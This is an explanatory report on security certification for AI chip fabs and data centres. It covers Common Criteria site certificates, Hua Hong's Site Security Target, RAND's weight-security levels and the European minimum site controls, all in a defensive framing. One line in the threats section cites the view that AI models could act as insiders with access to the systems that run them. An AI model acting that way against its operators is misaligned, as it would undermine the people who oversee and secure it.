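# Security certification of AI chip fabs and AI data centres

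## What a site certificate is and which sites AI depends on

A site certificate is a certification body's statement that a named site met stated security requirements when evaluators examined it. Chip factories, or "fabs", have held such certificates for years, mostly because they make the chips inside bank cards, passports and identity cards. The companies that buy those chips want assurance that nobody copied a secret or changed a circuit before the chips reached them. The data centres that train and run AI models do not yet have an equivalent certificate of their own. Interest in one has grown as the contents of these data centres have become more valuable. They hold hundreds of thousands of scarce chips, and they store trained models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

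### One fab and one data centre

GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other firms' designs, runs a wafer plant in Dresden. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued the plant's current certificate, *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), which covers only one phase of a chip's life, the manufacture of the integrated circuit. BSI lists six requirements, all from the life-cycle part (ALC) of the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products and the sites where companies develop and make them. The ALC requirements cover site security, version and change control, tools, and delivery.

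BSI certifies only that an approved laboratory evaluated the site under the scheme's rules and that the laboratory's conclusions are consistent with the evidence. The certificate applies only to this site, until 2 June 2028, and in conjunction with the certification report and the Site Security Target, which defines the site's boundaries, the threats considered and the requirements the site is claimed to meet. BSI gives no warranty, says the certificate is "not an endorsement of the site", and makes no finding about any particular chip.

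The previous certificate, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024), covered the same six requirements under an older edition of the standard. It is dated 7 March 2024 and ran to 15 May 2026, so the plant faces a new evaluation roughly every two years. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, reported that GlobalFoundries spent single-digit millions of euros over two years upgrading security and IT systems to certify the Dresden plant, and that the Dutch chip company NXP was a key driver of the certification. The certificate lets the plant make chips for payments, smart cards and digital IDs.

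Project Rainier, Amazon and Anthropic's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to research covered in Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A Dresden-style certificate for New Carlisle would name the campus and its boundary, record which attackers the evaluators considered, and attest to the controls on doors, staff, networks and deliveries. It would not cover the chips, which other companies made elsewhere, or the behaviour of the models running on them.

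Certification also requires a standard to assess sites against. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Drafting has since begun.

### Sites, products, management systems and operators

Security certificates cover different things, and press releases can easily blur the differences. A product certificate covers an object, such as a smart-card chip, which the Common Criteria call the target of evaluation. A site certificate covers a plant and supports product certification. BSI's *Site certification* explains that site findings are usually meant for reuse when several products, perhaps from different companies, pass through one plant. The evaluators of each product can then use those findings instead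 of auditing the plant again. The body certifying the product decides case by case whether to accept the site findings.

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, holds certificates of both kinds and describes them as "EAL6", the sixth of seven Common Criteria assurance levels. But these levels apply to product evaluations, in which evaluators also study the design and attack the finished chip. A fab can meet only the life-cycle requirements.

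A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures. For example, DNV's *Management System Certificate* for TSMC's Nanjing plant records that the plant's environmental management conforms to ISO 14001. Like the Dresden certificate, it lists an address and a period of validity, but it has no bearing on theft. ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding standard for information security, is more relevant. Its auditors check whether the organisation identifies its risks and has a working process for dealing with them, so the organisation has considerable freedom to choose its own controls.

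Certifying an operator means judging the company itself. Despite its name, the US "facility clearance" is a judgement of this kind, in which officials decide whether a company is eligible for access to classified information.

Evaluation is the examination, certification is the formal decision that follows it, and accreditation is an outside body's finding that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. Different organisations can evaluate and certify. In BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025), the chip maker UMC applied, the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated, and BSI certified. On the Nanjing certificate, DNV names its Dutch subsidiary as the "accredited unit". Industry usage is looser, and Semiconductor Digest writes of the "accreditation" of GlobalFoundries' plants, where a certifier would probably use another word.

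A certifier can be in a different country from the plant it certifies. BSI's certificates from early 2025 include ones for TSMC and UMC fabs in Taiwan, a Samsung production line in South Korea and three Amkor packaging sites in Taiwan. ANSSI (2025) reports on the French cybersecurity agency's certification of two Hua Hong fabs in Wuxi, China.

### How an accelerator reaches the data centre

An AI accelerator is a device built around a chip designed for training or running AI models. Nvidia's Blackwell processors are the example here because their supply chain is well documented. It runs through many sites with different owners, and each site has something an attacker could steal or alter.

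**Design.** Engineers set out what the chip must do, describe its logic, and use software to turn that description into a physical layout. They design some blocks themselves and license others, called "IP cores", from outside vendors. The work takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The design files are the obvious target for theft. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. A disloyal engineer or vendor could also add a hidden function to the layout, which the fab would then reproduce in every chip.

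**Mask making.** A mask maker writes the layout onto photomasks, patterned plates that work somewhat like stencils, with one for each patterning step. Someone who copies a full set learns a great deal about the circuit. Altering even one plate changes every wafer printed from it and leaves no trace in the designer's files.

**Wafer fabrication.** The fab builds circuits on a silicon disc, called a wafer, in hundreds of steps: laying down material, printing a pattern with light, etching, and implanting substances that change the silicon's electrical properties. Thieves could target the wafers, the process recipes or the waste, since a scrapped wafer still carries a customer's circuit. TSMC's certification covers work from mask design through storage and shipment to scrap. An insider who controls the equipment could alter a layer or a process step, though doing so without ruining the chips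 would take rare skill.

Existing certificates come closest to AI at this step. According to the hardware news site Wccftech, TSMC runs the process family used for Blackwell at Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC reported that ten of its fabs, including Fab 18A and Fab 18B, had passed BSI's site certification by February 2024. At least one plant that makes chips for AI accelerators has therefore been through a Common Criteria site evaluation, although TSMC sought it for customers who make security chips. If those certificates ran for about two years, as Dresden's do, TSMC has since had to renew them. A certificate may also cover only part of a complex. BSI's entry for Samsung's Hwaseong factory, for example, specifies a building and line.

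TSMC also makes Blackwell wafers at Fab 21 near Phoenix, Arizona. The first wafer appeared in October 2025, and NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* presents it as a sign that Blackwell had reached volume production.

**High-bandwidth memory.** Each Blackwell processor needs eight stacks of fast memory, made of chips piled on one another and joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Every stack now in production comes from SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea or from Micron in Taiwan and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Competitors would want the manufacturing know-how. A saboteur would be interested in the memory because the numbers that make up a running model pass through it.

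**Advanced packaging.** TSMC mounts two processor dies and the eight memory stacks on a slab of silicon that connects them, a technique it calls CoWoS. All its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan. A die made in Phoenix therefore travels roughly 7,000 miles to be packaged, and a certificate for the Arizona fab alone would cover neither the journey nor the packaging plant. Someone in that plant could swap a die, add a component or steal finished parts. New packaging plants in Arizona and Indiana will not start production before 2028.

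**Test.** Technicians test the dies before packaging, then run the packaged chips at extreme temperatures and voltages. Someone with the test programs can learn how a chip works inside. Manufacturers often load secret keys and close off debugging connections at about this stage, so a corrupt technician could copy the keys or leave a connection open.

**Server assembly.** Foxconn is building a factory in Houston to make server trays for Nvidia, and Wistron will assemble and test systems in Fort Worth. Both sites will receive processors packaged in Taiwan. Boards get their firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware, during assembly. An attacker who alters it may keep control of a server even after its operating system is reinstalled.

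**Installation.** Technicians connect the servers to the data centre's networks, power and cooling. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power equipment before they arrive. The tools can be cheap. RAND, a US research organisation, mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that fabs make an accelerator's processor dies about 16 weeks before it ships. A buyer relying on a site certificate therefore has to check whether the fab's certificate was valid when the dies were made, not just on the day of delivery.

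### What attackers want

The most portable valuable asset in a running AI data centre is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, usually with the other data engineers need to resume from that point. One training run can leave many such copies to guard.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would prefer a model's weights to the recipe for training it. The computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who has the weights pays only the running cost and avoids the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The defender's one advantage is that weights can run to terabytes, which is too much to memorise and hard to move unnoticed.

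That advantage does not apply to the ideas behind a model. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers knowledge that can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and lists 44 ways of stealing it.

Attackers can steal model weights through the data centre's main network, through the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, or through a covert channel. They can also infer secrets such as encryption keys by measuring the hardware's electromagnetic or power emissions. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this.

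**Tampering** changes something and leaves it in service: a chip, a piece of firmware, the training data, the model itself.

**Sabotage** aims to stop or degrade the work. Thiergart expects the incentive for it to grow as AI systems do more of AI research, because delaying a rival by weeks would then be worth more. Sabotage can be subtle, such as interfering with cooling controls, or very crude. On 1 March 2026, for example, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages.

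**Insiders** are a threat in all of these cases. Attackers can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired. RAND's experts disagreed about much but agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Thiergart would also count AI models as a new kind of insider, with access to the systems that run them.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who the attacker is. RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to military takeover. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND assigned defences against each attack to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on it, then adjusted the results through further rounds of consultation. Each level includes the controls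 of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker a system should probably withstand | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
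| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in top-priority operations | The most capable states, in attacks they mount rarely and tailor to the target |

The scale is now widely used, but it has limits that matter for certification. RAND considered only the theft of weights and set aside integrity and availability, so a high level does not show how well a site would withstand sabotage. SL2 does not cover insiders. The experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones, so SL4 and SL5, the most consequential levels, are also the least settled. RAND also states that its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most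 leading AI companies were somewhere between completing SL2 and reaching SL3, but no certifier had checked this.

### Three ways to supply the assurance

One option is to extend the chip industry's certificates by applying the Common Criteria site procedure to the fabs, packaging plants and perhaps data centres on which AI depends. Another is to write a new standard that starts from the AI data centre and the attackers it faces, as IAPS recommends. A third is to put the assurance in hardware and software by building machines that can prove their identity and what code they have loaded, so that a customer relies less on the security of the building that houses them.

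The case for extending site certificates to AI is inferred from existing practice, and nobody has proposed doing so. BSI and TSMC say site certificates help companies that need their products certified, and TSMC is referring to security chips. The other approaches do have advocates, who often combine them. For example, RAND's controls for SL4 include confidential computing (in which hardware prevents even a machine's administrator from reading the data), more guards, and a ban on personal devices near the equipment.

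The approaches differ on four points: whether a fab's certification implies that its chips are sound, whether findings from one site or scheme apply to another, what goes unchecked inside a certified building, and who could issue the certificates and rely on them.

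## Extending the chip industry's site certificates to AI

Anyone who wants independent assurance about the plants that make AI chips could build on Common Criteria site certification instead of creating a new standard. Laboratories already know how to evaluate a fab, certification bodies in Germany and France already issue the certificates, and the largest contract chipmaker has put some of its newest plants through the process.

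BSI developed the procedure to spare plants repeated audits, and it saves more of them when the supply chain is longer. *Site Certification*, BSI's 2007 guidance, describes products that pass through a dozen or more sites around the world. A single mask shop may serve many chip companies, whose products go to different laboratories under different national schemes. In BSI's example of a product being certified in Australia, one Australian laboratory would have to travel around the world to visit every site itself. Site certificates allow a laboratory near each plant to make the visit instead.

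AI accelerators have a similar supply chain, but it is more concentrated. Several competing designers depend on the same few TSMC fabs and packaging plants, so one audit of a plant could serve all of them. The audit might not replace other checks, however. TSMC promotes its certificates as a way for customers to save time, but in 2023 it also completed security questionnaires from 21 customers and passed security reviews by six.

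The extension to AI remains an inference from this practice: neither BSI's guidance nor TSMC's account mentions AI accelerators.

### How a site earns a certificate

BSI's guidance is formally advisory, but national schemes still use it. BSI cites it on the two most recent certificates for GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant (BSI, 2024; BSI, 2026), and ANSSI cites it in the November 2025 report on Hua Hong's fabs in Wuxi.

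The operator first defines the site, which can be a whole campus, one building, a single production line or parts of several locations. The physical boundary is a list of addresses, buildings and floors. The logical boundary is the part of a product's life cycle that the site handles, such as making wafers but not designing the circuit.

Next, the operator writes the Site Security Target (SST). It describes the site, names the edition of the Common Criteria and the requirements the site claims to meet, and states how capable an attacker the site should withstand (the "attack potential"). It then lists threats and the objectives that address them, and explains how the site meets each requirement. For each threat, it must identify an attacker or other cause, an asset and a harmful action. BSI's examples include a paid hacker copying design files and a cleaner stealing source code.

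BSI calls this statement of the security problem "axiomatic" under the Common Criteria. Evaluators check that the operator has described the threats clearly and that the objectives address all of them, but the standard does not govern how the operator chose them. A fab could therefore add a threat specific to AI chips, such as a rival altering an accelerator's circuit, without anyone amending the standard, but it could also omit that threat and still pass.

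A licensed laboratory then evaluates the SST and the documents behind it. There may be no product to examine at this stage, so the evaluators look at processes. For example, they check whether the plant has a procedure for labelling every chip correctly. They can check whether staff follow the procedures by examining records from earlier products and visiting the site.

The laboratory reports to the certification body, which issues a certificate and a certification report if the site has passed. If the site fails, the operator may revise the SST or redraw the boundary and try again. The final certificate shows only the boundary that passed, so it may leave out a part of the plant that caused problems.

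If a plant changes slightly before its certificate expires, the certification body can keep the certificate in force through a maintenance procedure. Larger changes require recertification, and an expired certificate requires a re-evaluation. Certificates are not always renewed in time. UMC's previous certificate for its headquarters and Fab 12A, listed by BSI (2022), expired on 28 February 2025, and its successor is dated 19 March, 19 days later (BSI, 2025).

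When a later product evaluation relies on the site, the evaluators check that the site's certificate is still valid and that the site's attack potential is at least as high as the product's. If the product passes through several sites, they also have to combine the findings, a step called splicing.

### The codes on a fab's certificate

A fab's certificate lists its requirements as codes such as ALC_DVS.2. The middle letters identify the subject, and a higher number means a stricter version. The certificates for Dresden and UMC's Fab 12A both include the following six requirements.

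| Code | Subject | What the site has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_CMC.5 | Control of versions and changes | An automated system permits only authorised changes, records who made each one and when, and identifies what else the change affects. The person who accepts an item is not the person who developed it. |
| ALC_CMS.5 | What the change-control system covers | The system's list takes in the product and its parts, design data, security flaws and development tools. |
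| ALC_DVS.2 | Security of the site | Physical, procedural and staff measures protect the design and the product, and the operator can justify that they are sufficient. |
| ALC_LCD.1 | Life cycle | A documented model explains how the product is developed, made and maintained, and where the site fits in. |
| ALC_DEL.1 | Delivery | Procedures protect the finished product on its way to the user. |
| ALC_TAT.3 | Tools and techniques | The operator uses well-defined development tools and records their settings. The requirement extends to subcontractors' tools. |

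Only ALC_DVS deals with security in the everyday sense of guards, locks and firewalls. Most of the others deal with keeping track of what every item is, which version it is, and who changed it. This helps against tampering as well as mistakes, because a saboteur who alters a production recipe is making an unauthorised change, which a good change-control system should block or record.

BSI requires every certified site to meet some version of the first three codes in the table. The minimum for site security is ALC_DVS.1, under which the operator identifies its security measures. ALC_DVS.2 also requires the operator to justify that those measures are enough. Everything else is optional for a single site.

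Another optional requirement, ALC_FLR, covers how a company tracks security flaws, corrects them and informs its users. The Dresden, UMC and Hua Hong certificates do not include it. A wafer fab may have little use for it, but it would matter much more for AI servers, whose firmware needs fixes throughout their working lives.

The codes alone do not show how much work a requirement involved at a particular plant. A note on the Dresden certificates refers the reader to the certification report for how relevant each requirement is at the site. Hua Hong also runs wafer fabs, but its certificate omits ALC_DEL and ALC_TAT, for reasons given in its SST.

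### Hua Hong's Site Security Target

Hua Hong, a Chinese contract chipmaker, has two fabs in Wuxi, near Shanghai. An engineer in its customer quality department wrote the SST for both fabs, which is public on ANSSI's website. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) describes the sites as part of the production chain for smart cards and other security products.

At Fab 7, the boundary covers the cleanroom, the security control room, a server room, the warehouse for security products and the room where staff prepare customers' design files. At Fab 9, it covers the cleanroom, the security control room and a server room. Hua Hong receives a customer's layout file, prepares it and sends it to a mask shop or back to the customer. It then receives the finished masks and makes the wafers. Mask making is outside the boundary.

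**Assets.** Fei lists company security procedures, customers' layout data, test data, and physical products, including masks, wafers and scrap. Fei does not count the integrity of the production machines and tools as an asset, but writes that the site has measures to protect it. For a smart-card fab, this omission may just be a matter of wording. An AI chip buyer worried about sabotage would probably want the machines on the list, because someone who controls them can alter a chip without changing the customer's design file.

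**Threats.** There are seven, and they describe the attackers in some detail. One thief has little money but plenty of time, and may wear the site's working clothes as a disguise. Another is an experienced burglar with specialised equipment, possibly hired for the job. Fei concedes that ordinary security may not completely defeat this burglar, and suggests safes, strong rooms and the splitting of sensitive data such as keys. The list also includes:

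- a hacker, possibly paid, who gets into the production network;
- an employee, contractor or trainee who mixes up products or machine settings by accident;
- staff or subcontractors who reach systems they have no right to use;
- an outsider who bribes or extorts one employee;
- an attacker who intercepts a shipment.

None of these attackers is explicitly a state. The SST assumes attackers with high attack potential, but that rating combines expertise, time, access and equipment and does not correspond to a level on RAND's scale. RAND's top two levels concern intelligence agencies, which might recruit several employees at once or spend years placing one. An SST for AI chips could include such an attacker, and the evaluators would then have to decide whether the site's measures were sufficient against it.

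**Policies and objectives.** Fei also sets out nine policies, which are rules the site must follow, and 17 security objectives. Six of the objectives address the threat of the bribed employee. They include background checks and confidentiality agreements for staff, controlled destruction of scrap, encrypted data transfers and a rule called "zero balance". Under zero balance, the site tracks every security device, working or defective, and an automated check or two employees must confirm each handover, so that what comes in matches what goes out. Fei then links the rule to the ALC requirements, including the part of ALC_DVS.2 that requires evidence that staff follow the security measures. Evaluators can therefore trace the threat to a specific procedure and to the records that show staff follow it.

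**Exclusions and assumptions.** Fei leaves out ALC_TAT because Hua Hong does not write or compile source code. Fei also leaves out ALC_DEL, which covers delivery to the final user, because the Wuxi sites ship to the chip company that ordered the wafers. Fei treats those shipments under ALC_DVS. The site's change control does not cover the customer's specifications.

The SST rests on five assumptions about matters outside Hua Hong's control. For example, customers must supply correct specifications and label what they send. Another assumption is that each device's self-protecting features are fully operational. This matters for AI chips because designers build smart-card chips to resist an attacker who physically holds them, whereas an accelerator may have much weaker defences of this kind. A fab that copied the assumption into a new SST would be relying on protection that the product might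 not have.

Copying is a real possibility. The method's designers encouraged a standard form, and their slides describe threats, policies and objectives as "boilerplate". In *How to Write Site Security Targets*, Krummeck, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2006) saw this as an advantage because it kept the extra work small, but admitted that the formal content "may be questionable" when it derives from other evaluations. The Wuxi document seems to contain traces of a template. Fei writes that the sites do not directly contribute to product development, but later describes a "development network" with separate directories for different projects.

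ANSSI (2025) issued the site's certificate on 17 November 2025, three and a half months after the date on the SST and two months after the laboratory, SERMA Safety & Security, completed its report. The audit is valid until 11 December 2027, and ANSSI tells companies that use the fabs to check whether the SST's assumptions hold for their own products. ANSSI also found that the fabs met all the Minimum Site Security Requirements (MSSR), the European list of controls for high-assurance evaluations. However, the SST cites a different version of the MSSR (version 2, March 2025) from the one in ANSSI's report (version 3.1, December 2023).

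### Which plants are certified, and for how long

GlobalFoundries received its certificate for Dresden in May 2020, according to *GloFo fab gets BSI certification* (2020), and has renewed it since. The terms are short, as the dates below show.

| Site | Certificate issued | Valid until | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries Fab 1, Dresden | 7 March 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Expired and replaced |
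| GlobalFoundries Fab 1, Dresden | 2026 | 2 June 2028 | Valid |
| UMC headquarters and Fab 12A, Taiwan | 22 November 2022 | 28 February 2025 | Expired and replaced |
| UMC headquarters and Fab 12A, Taiwan | 19 March 2025 | 10 May 2027 | Valid |
| Hua Hong Fab 7 and Fab 9, Wuxi | 17 November 2025 | 11 December 2027 (audit) | Valid |
| TSMC Fab 18A, Fab 18B and Advanced Backend Fab 6A | By February 2024 | Not stated by TSMC | Uncertain |

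GlobalFoundries, UMC and Hua Hong use older manufacturing processes than the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Their certificates are good evidence that the procedure works in a large commercial fab, but these plants do not make the leading AI accelerators.

TSMC's Fab 14 was the first to be certified. In 2021, TSMC listed site certificates for four wafer fabs and two "backend" plants, which handle later steps such as packaging. It listed Fab 18A separately, under product certification. Ten of its fabs had been certified by February 2024, including a packaging plant, Advanced Backend Fab 6A. TSMC had built the security systems into this plant and Fab 18 in advance and obtained certification while they were starting up. It expected two more packaging plants, Advanced Backend Fabs 6B and 6C, to pass during 2024.

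Fab 18 is the strongest link between site certification and AI chips because of its role in making Blackwell, but its certificate may be out of date and may not cover AI chips. TSMC gives no expiry dates, and the certificates have probably come up for renewal since. BSI's entries from January to April 2025 include two groups of TSMC fabs but neither Fab 18 nor Advanced Backend Fab 6. TSMC may well have renewed the certificates at another time, but a buyer would need to see the current one. The buyer would also need the SST, because a certificate obtained for security chips may cover only the rooms, staff and procedures that handle those chips. TSMC's account does not establish that Advanced Backend Fab 6A packages AI accelerators.

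Certification is fairly common among Asian chip companies. In a press release carried by DIGITIMES, TÜV NORD Taiwan claims that it and TÜV Informationstechnik, the laboratory that evaluated UMC, have helped 12 chip companies obtain BSI certification for more than 20 factories. This self-reported figure suggests that laboratories already have experience they could apply to AI-related plants.

### Why an "EAL6 site" does not make an EAL6 chip

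TSMC's phrase "EAL6 level" comes from the scale of evaluation assurance levels (EALs) for products, and a site can meet only the life-cycle part of a level. The six codes on the Dresden and UMC certificates are those the Common Criteria prescribe for the life cycle at EAL6, so "EAL6 site" is shorthand for a plant that is fit to take part in making an EAL6 product. ANSSI's wording is more careful. Its report describes the Hua Hong fabs as suitable for product certifications up to EAL6, while the certificate lists the ALC codes and no EAL. ANSSI's *UTAC USG3 Singapore* (2025), the entry for a plant that adds tiny solder contacts to wafers, gives the assurance level as "NA".

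A product certificate differs from a site certificate in its requirements and duration. BSI (2026) certified an Infineon trusted platform module, a chip that stores a computer's keys and helps verify its software, at EAL4 with additional requirements. One of these, AVA_VAN.4, covers vulnerability analysis and has no counterpart on a site certificate. The module's certificate is valid until February 2031, a far longer term than a fab's.

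A chip made in an "EAL6" fab can therefore be certified at EAL4 or not at all. A Blackwell processor gains no assurance level from its fab's certificate, because the evaluators who certified the fab did not examine the processor's design or attack the chip. BSI's procedure can spare the customer a repeat of the site audit, but evaluators must still analyse the design, test the product and attack it. TSMC's 2021 account overstates the benefit when it claims that customers "do not need to spend any time" on certifying their products.

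### What certification costs

GlobalFoundries spent single-digit millions of euros upgrading its existing plant in Dresden. Evertiq's *Globalfoundries Dresden certified to manufacture secure products* reports the same sum but does not separate out the laboratory's fees, and the figure predates the renewals.

A certified site also commits its staff to ongoing security work. Hua Hong's objectives include weekly security meetings, quarterly meetings on security metrics and events, and a yearly internal audit. The alarms, access systems and logs also need regular checks.

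These costs look small compared with the billions needed to build a modern fab. Certification may also cost less for a new plant than it did for Dresden, because a company can plan for it during construction, as TSMC did with Fab 18. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a maker of AI chips from seeking certification. The Dresden plant had a customer, NXP, pressing for certification, and passing would open up a new line of business.

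### What would have to change for AI

ANSSI calls site certification a subset of the work required to certify a product. Makers of passport and payment chips need the product certificate to sell their chips, but buyers of AI accelerators do not usually ask for one. To extend site certificates to AI, either accelerators would have to go through Common Criteria product evaluation, or buyers would have to use the site certificates directly. Buyers who did so would have to make the checks that a product's evaluators normally make: whether the site's attack potential is high enough, whether its assumptions hold, and whether the various sites fit together.

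Someone would also have to decide which threats matter. Security chips have protection profiles, which set common requirements for a type of product, and Fei takes Hua Hong's life-cycle phases, assets and threats from two of them. The industry keeps these profiles current. In March 2026 the trade association Eurosmart announced in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) that BSI had published an updated version of one. A comparable profile for accelerators could list AI-specific assets, such as the keys that protect a server's firmware, and give every fab the same starting point.

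BSI's guidance rules out writing a protection profile for sites, which would be more direct. Without a common product profile, each plant would draw up its own list of threats, and two fabs with identical codes on their certificates might have prepared for different attackers.

Site certificates are harder to apply to data centres than to fabs. BSI defines a site as any part of the environment in which a company develops an existing or planned product. A data centre that trains an AI model could meet that definition if the model is the product. The weights would then be under change control, and ALC_DVS would cover the security of the building and its networks. But the developer would have to describe the model as a target of evaluation, and Common Criteria evaluators have little experience with products that consist of billions of learned numbers.

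A data centre that only runs finished models is further from the method's purpose. The ALC requirements cover a product's development, production, delivery and maintenance, but not its use by a customer, which is when a cloud operator holds somebody else's weights.

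## What assessors check in a chip fab

The Common Criteria require a site to have sufficient security measures but do not define how strong a wall must be or who may log in from home, so each evaluator has to judge what is sufficient. To make these judgements more consistent, certification bodies in six European countries, including BSI and ANSSI, agreed on a common minimum in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (MSSR, 2023). Chip companies and laboratories contributed to it, and evaluators use it to prepare a checklist for the site visit.

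The MSSR is for products that must resist attackers with high attack potential, mainly smart cards and similar chips. Version 3.1 also covers larger devices with protective casings, such as payment terminals. This version is still in "trial use" for both groups and serves as guidance for site certification. The EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, has its own edition, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). That edition follows version 3.0 and applies to smart cards and similar devices.

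### Objectives, policies and measures

Each control in the MSSR has an objective, a policy and a set of measures, and some also have examples. The control for a site's outer boundary illustrates how they fit together:

- **Objective:** the site has at least two lines of defence, one that detects intruders and one that stops them.
- **Policy:** the operator has a written policy on how the two layers work together.
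- **Measures:** among other things, the operator should show that the stopping layer holds for longer than guards or police take to arrive.
- **Examples:** a fence with sensors could detect intruders, and a concrete wall could stop them.

For every control that applies to it, a site must meet the objective and have the policy in place. It can change, replace or omit a measure if it gives the evaluator clear evidence that it still reaches the required level of security. The examples are only illustrations.

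An operator can omit a whole control only by justifying why it does not apply. The MSSR also adjusts some controls to the type of site. For example, a design office that handles chip data but no physical chips can use a secured network instead of a wall as its stopping layer.

Where the MSSR uses the word "should", an operator who chooses another option has to explain why. Sections marked "informative" are not mandatory. One covers known flaws in the site's software and systems, including how the operator learns of them and patches them. Another covers security requirements for new computer systems. Both would matter a great deal to a fab, which is full of computer-controlled machines.

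### Why ISO/IEC 27001 is neither necessary nor sufficient

The MSSR follows the structure of the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, so staff at a fab certified to that standard will recognise the headings. But the certificate is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to pass a Common Criteria evaluation, according to the Joint Interpretation Library.

A fab does not need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because evaluators assess its security measures, which can be good without one, and operators can organise their security documents however they like. They can submit documents written for ISO/IEC 27001, follow the chapters of the Minimum Site Security Requirements (MSSR) or use another structure.

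ISO certification is insufficient for a Common Criteria evaluation because ISO auditors let the company choose its own controls and accept some risks. A Common Criteria evaluator checks whether the site protects the chip's design and production against an attacker of a stated strength. Under Common Criteria, the operator cannot accept a risk that leaves a mandatory objective unmet.

TSMC has both ISO 27001 and Common Criteria certification. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, it has held ISO 27001 certification since 2008, with a visit every year and a full audit every three years, and the current certificate is valid until April 2029. This certificate mainly covers customers' design and manufacturing information, including the preparation of mask data. The Common Criteria certification also covers the physical product, including scrap.

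### Assets and people

Assessors first need to know what the site is protecting, so the operator must identify its assets, give each one an owner and state what kind of protection it needs. The assets include designs, masks, wafers, rejects, scrap, test programs, passwords and the alarm system. The operator then classifies information about the product by how widely it is known. The class determines many other rules, including those on remote access.

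| Class | Who has the information | Remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | No restriction |
| Restricted | The company, and others who have signed a confidentiality agreement | Allowed under normal company rules |
| Sensitive | Specific teams in the company | Allowed only with special safeguards, though one paragraph forbids it |
| Critical | A few named people who need it for their work | Forbidden |
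| Very critical | Those with access to chip designs so large and specialised that a thief would struggle to take them unnoticed | Forbidden |

For the top two classes, the site should apply a two-person rule, under which nobody can reach or handle the item alone.

The personnel controls cover a person's whole employment. The operator should check the backgrounds of candidates, contractors and outside users in proportion to what they will handle. Staff must sign confidentiality terms that continue after they leave, and should receive security training every year. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the operator must promptly withdraw any access they no longer need. An assessor can check this by comparing the list of recent leavers with active badges and accounts.

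These controls work better against careless or dishonest employees than against someone an intelligence agency has placed in the fab. The MSSR's examples of background checks are references, application papers and criminal records, and a well-prepared agent would probably pass all three.

### Barriers, alarms, guards and visitors

The MSSR gives examples of each defensive layer. Sensors on a fence, cameras with motion detection or a guard post staffed day and night can detect intruders. Concrete, brick or a light wall reinforced with steel plate more than 3 mm thick can stop them. The operator must also protect air ducts, cable ducts and other openings.

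Guards are therefore one option for detection, but an intrusion alarm is mandatory and should connect to a security centre that operates around the clock. Sites divide this work differently. At UTAC's solder-contact plant in Singapore, guards stand at the employee entrance and at the receiving and shipping areas, and patrol during working hours (Perumal, 2025, *UTAC USG3 Site Public Site Security Target*). At a mask shop in Round Rock, Texas, covered under an older version of the MSSR, an outside security company monitors the building and responds to alarms after hours (Caffrey, 2017, *PV3-00200 Site Security Target Toppan Lite*).

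A high-security area is one where people can reach critical or very critical material, or where staff control the alarms and badges. Entry should require two forms of proof, such as a badge and a PIN. If the site needs a complete record of who went in and out, it must install an automated mantrap, a small chamber with doors at both ends that admits one person at a time. The access system must log every attempt to enter. The person who sets access rights should not also issue badges, because anyone who did both could let an accomplice in.

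Visitors should show official photo identification, wear a badge and stay with an escort. Their route should keep them from seeing restricted areas by accident. For deliveries, the site should admit only drivers and trucks on an approved list, and drivers should stay in the loading area. Cameras must cover that area clearly enough to reveal any unplanned loading or unloading.

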